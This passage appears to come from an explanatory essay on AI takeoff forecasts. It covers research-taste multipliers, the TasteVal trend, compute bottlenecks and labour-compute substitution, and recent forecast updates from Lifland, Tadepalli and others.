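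In a taste-only singularity, each doubling of AI's abilities comes faster than the last through better taste alone, with no help from extra compute or better coding. Suppose taste doubles *m* times for every doubling of algorithmic efficiency, and the next doubling of efficiency requires *β* more doublings of research effort to arrive just as quickly. Each doubling then takes 2^(*β* − *m*) times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates if *m* is greater than *β*. This is Cunningham and colleagues' condition again, with taste as the only thing that raises research effort. With *β* at 1 and a first doubling that takes six months, the doublings take this many months:

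| *m* | 1st | 2nd | 5th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.0 | 6.9 | 10.4 | 20.9 |
| 1.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 1.2 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 3.4 | 1.7 |

With *m* at 1.2, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than four years, which is where the word "singularity" comes from. In the model, progress runs into limits long before that point. Since August, the model has also accounted for a company having to train a new AI system before it can benefit from better methods, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

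A small difference in either rate therefore determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, and neither rate is well known. With Lifland's original settings, 38% of simulations produced a taste-only singularity.

### Fifty times the median researcher

The model assumes that taste grows exponentially with ability. A one-in-a-thousand researcher is about three standard deviations above the median and, in the model, has 3.7 times the median researcher's taste. Each further three standard deviations multiplies taste by 3.7 again, so an AI nine standard deviations above the median would have about 50 times (3.7³) the median researcher's taste.

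The 12-person survey is the only direct support for this curve, and it covers only the human range. On a bell curve, fewer than one person in a billion billion is nine standard deviations above average, so no one at that level has ever been observed. If each standard deviation beyond the best human raised taste by half as much on a logarithmic scale, the same AI would have 14 times the median taste instead of 50. More importantly, *m* would fall as AI passed the human range, which might stop an acceleration that had already started.

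The gains from better taste may flatten somewhat. If a top researcher learns something useful from two in ten of her experiments, perfect selection among experiments of the same kind could make her at most five times as productive. To do better, an AI would have to design more informative experiments or work out answers from results it already has. It might well do both, but skill at choosing experiments doesn't guarantee it. The model caps taste, but the cap has little effect near the human range.

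Research taste may also go out of date. Researchers acquire it by seeing which experiments work, and what they learn from this year's AI systems may not apply to a very different design. In the model, AI's taste never declines in this way.

### What TasteVal does to the forecasts

Until 2026, modellers had to guess how fast AI's taste was improving. Jaffe and Sherburn tried replacing the guess with the trend from TasteVal, their test of experimental taste. Since the release of GPT-5.2 in December 2025, the compute multiplier of leading models has doubled every 4.6 ECI points, compared with every 15.7 points before. Kokotajlo's settings from August implied a doubling about every 8 points. With 10,000 simulations, the change had these effects:

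| | Kokotajlo's settings | With TasteVal's trend |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |
| Median date of superintelligence | mid-2030 | late 2028 |

If a doubling of efficiency adds 4.5 ECI points, as in Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, *m* rises from about 0.56 to 0.98. But the 95% interval for TasteVal's trend runs from 3.1 to 8.8 points per doubling, so the data are still compatible with the rate Kokotajlo had assumed.

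Jaffe and Sherburn call these results naive extrapolations rather than forecasts. Extrapolating this way means assuming that a trend less than a year old will continue, and that taste improves as fast in research at a large laboratory as on small tasks with one chip and a reliable score. It also means assuming that the parts of taste Jaffe and Sherburn did not measure, such as choosing which problems to solve, improve as fast as the part they did.

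The last assumption is the most doubtful, because models are much worse at judging proposals than at improving a design once they have results. If the two halves of taste matter equally, and the unmeasured half doubles only every 15.7 points, as experimental taste used to, taste as a whole would double about every 7 points. That is close to Kokotajlo's original setting, so most of the change in the forecast would disappear.

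In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) models a similar possibility. The model separates judging whether a small-scale gain will survive at full scale from judging whether the gain matters at all, for instance whether a higher test score means a better AI system. A laboratory can check the first by running the larger experiment, but the second may become clear only when people use the system. If both kinds of judgement improve by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, AI surpasses the top experts at virtually all tasks in June 2027. If judgement about what matters improves by only half a standard deviation, the date moves to February 2029. The half is a guess, but in the model, slow progress on this one part of taste delays the outcome by 20 months without preventing it.

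### TasteVal in the other model

Jaffe and Sherburn also added taste to Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, which had left it for future work. A doubling every 4.6 points makes experiment compute go about 15% further with each ECI point, very close to the threshold. But taste improves only the part of research spending that goes to experiments. The rest of the gain has to come from better AI researchers. Let *γ* be the proportion of extra copies that one ECI point is worth. The loop then sustains itself if

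experiments' share × 0.151 + AI researchers' share × *γ* > 0.154

Estimates of *γ* run from 0.15 to 0.3. How high it has to be depends on how the laboratory spends its research budget:

| People | Experiments | AI researchers | *γ* needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 0.16 |
| 0% | 90% | 10% | 0.18 |
| 33% | 10% | 57% | 0.24 |
| 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.31 |

A fully automated laboratory would meet the condition over most of the estimated range, but a laboratory that still spent a third of its budget on people and another third on experiments would not meet it even at the top of the range.

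Today's laboratories look more like the bottom row. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training a model, and another that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work that did not directly produce a public model. On these figures, better taste could make progress self-sustaining only after AI had taken over most of the work that people still do, much of which is choosing what to research. The calculation also assumes that the 0.15 to 0.3 does not already include some benefit from taste. If it does, the calculation counts that benefit twice.

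### Too few chips for the experiments

The main objection to self-sustaining acceleration is that a million AI researchers would still have to share the same chips for their experiments. How much this matters depends on how well labour can replace compute, for example by finding bugs before an experiment starts or designing a smaller test.

The AI Futures Model combines the two in a standard economic formula. With equal weights, it is

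throughput = (½ × compute^*ρ* + ½ × labour^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

where a lower *ρ* means that labour is a worse substitute. The model's central value is −0.155. If compute stays fixed, throughput grows by these factors:

| | 100 times the labour | 10,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ρ* close to 0 | 10 | 100 | no limit |
| *ρ* = −0.155 | 7 | 22 | 87 |
| *ρ* = −1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The equal weights are only an illustration, and the table leaves out the model's penalties for doing more work in parallel. Still, the table shows that when two modellers disagree only about *ρ*, one can expect an explosion and the other almost nothing.

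In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how well labour replaces compute, using changes in the relative prices of researchers and compute. Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive. According to Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the estimates range from no substitution to easy substitution. The estimation is difficult partly because nobody outside the companies knows whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. If they do, a laboratory with ten times the compute may not be able to run any more experiments than before.

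One direct but expensive test would be to randomly assign teams different amounts of labour and compute and compare what they achieve. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories could at least ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the chips or both.

### Taste stretches compute

The best reply to this objection is that better taste gets more progress from the same chips. In the AI Futures Model, doubling taste doubles every number in the table above, including the limits. With *ρ* at −1, unlimited labour can only double throughput, but a tenfold improvement in taste makes research ten times as productive with no extra labour. TasteVal gives this some support, since its best model needed less than half the experts' chip time. Lifland adds that laboratories with plenty of AI labour could move to research that needs fewer chips.

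The reply is weaker for experiments that have to be large. Suppose a researcher needs eight full-scale training runs to settle on a new design, and better taste reduces this to one. She gets eight times as much out of her compute, but she still has to wait for that one run to finish. TasteVal can't show how much taste helps with such experiments, because every experiment in it had to fit on one chip.

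Good methods may also be useful only in large models, as the transformer's growing advantage suggests. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which each improvement in methods helps only after training compute has grown to match it. In that case, capabilities would stop rising if the number of chips were fixed, however good AI's taste became. They also point out that growing compute may be why researchers found methods that suit large models. If compute stopped growing, human and AI researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work well in small training runs.

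Evidence from inside an AI laboratory would help most. The Indian Express reported that METR saw no sign of significant bottlenecks at Anthropic that would prevent further progress, but Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks.

### AI researchers need chips too

Tadepalli's model deals with the shortage of chips for running AI researchers, but does not cover the compute needed for experiments. It also avoids the usual assumption that enough weak researchers can match a strong one. Under that assumption, a large enough group of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

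Tadepalli separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work each chip does on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, research still has to wait for people to do the tasks AI can't. If only capability improves, a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more tasks. For progress to feed on itself, both have to improve fast enough to more than offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

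Efficiency has been growing about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. On these figures, each doubling of total research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, when 2 is the minimum for acceleration. Capability clears its own threshold easily. Tadepalli then varied all the inputs within the range of published estimates:

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both fast enough, so progress accelerates | 49% |
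| Only capability fast enough | 37% |
| Only efficiency fast enough | 7% |
| Neither fast enough | 7% |

Tadepalli stresses that the 49% is not a probability of an explosion, because the inputs are too poorly known. The estimate of how fast efficiency is improving adds more uncertainty than all the other inputs together.

The capability estimate may be too optimistic about taste. It ranks research tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length. Each doubling of that length then automates about 60% of the remaining work. But AI is bad at some short tasks, such as choosing a research problem, which a researcher can do in an afternoon. If such tasks make up much of the remaining work, AI will automate it more slowly than the trend in task length suggests, and capability could become the bottleneck after all.

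Better taste would improve efficiency, because in this model doing a task better for the same cost counts as an efficiency gain. But Tadepalli's main data come from the falling cost of answering graduate-level science questions, so they are weak evidence of how fast taste is improving.

### Forecasts since November

METR's report on Anthropic led several forecasters to expect faster progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's help. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of this below 4%, even in the most aggressive version of their model. All of them now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down.

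Part of the update comes from keeping only the simulations in which AI's contribution had reached 1.7 by November, which had a median date of February 2027. When Lifland and colleagues also required a contribution of 1.2 in May, the dates moved later because the remaining simulations had slower growth. Extending the recent trend in research taste gave July or September 2027, and extending the uplift reported by staff gave mid-2028.

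Selecting simulations this way assumes that the model is basically right but had the wrong settings. Lifland and colleagues could not establish why the model had gone wrong. If AI's contribution rose for a reason the model leaves out, the simulations that match the rise may predict later progress poorly. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz agrees that forecasts should move earlier, but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.
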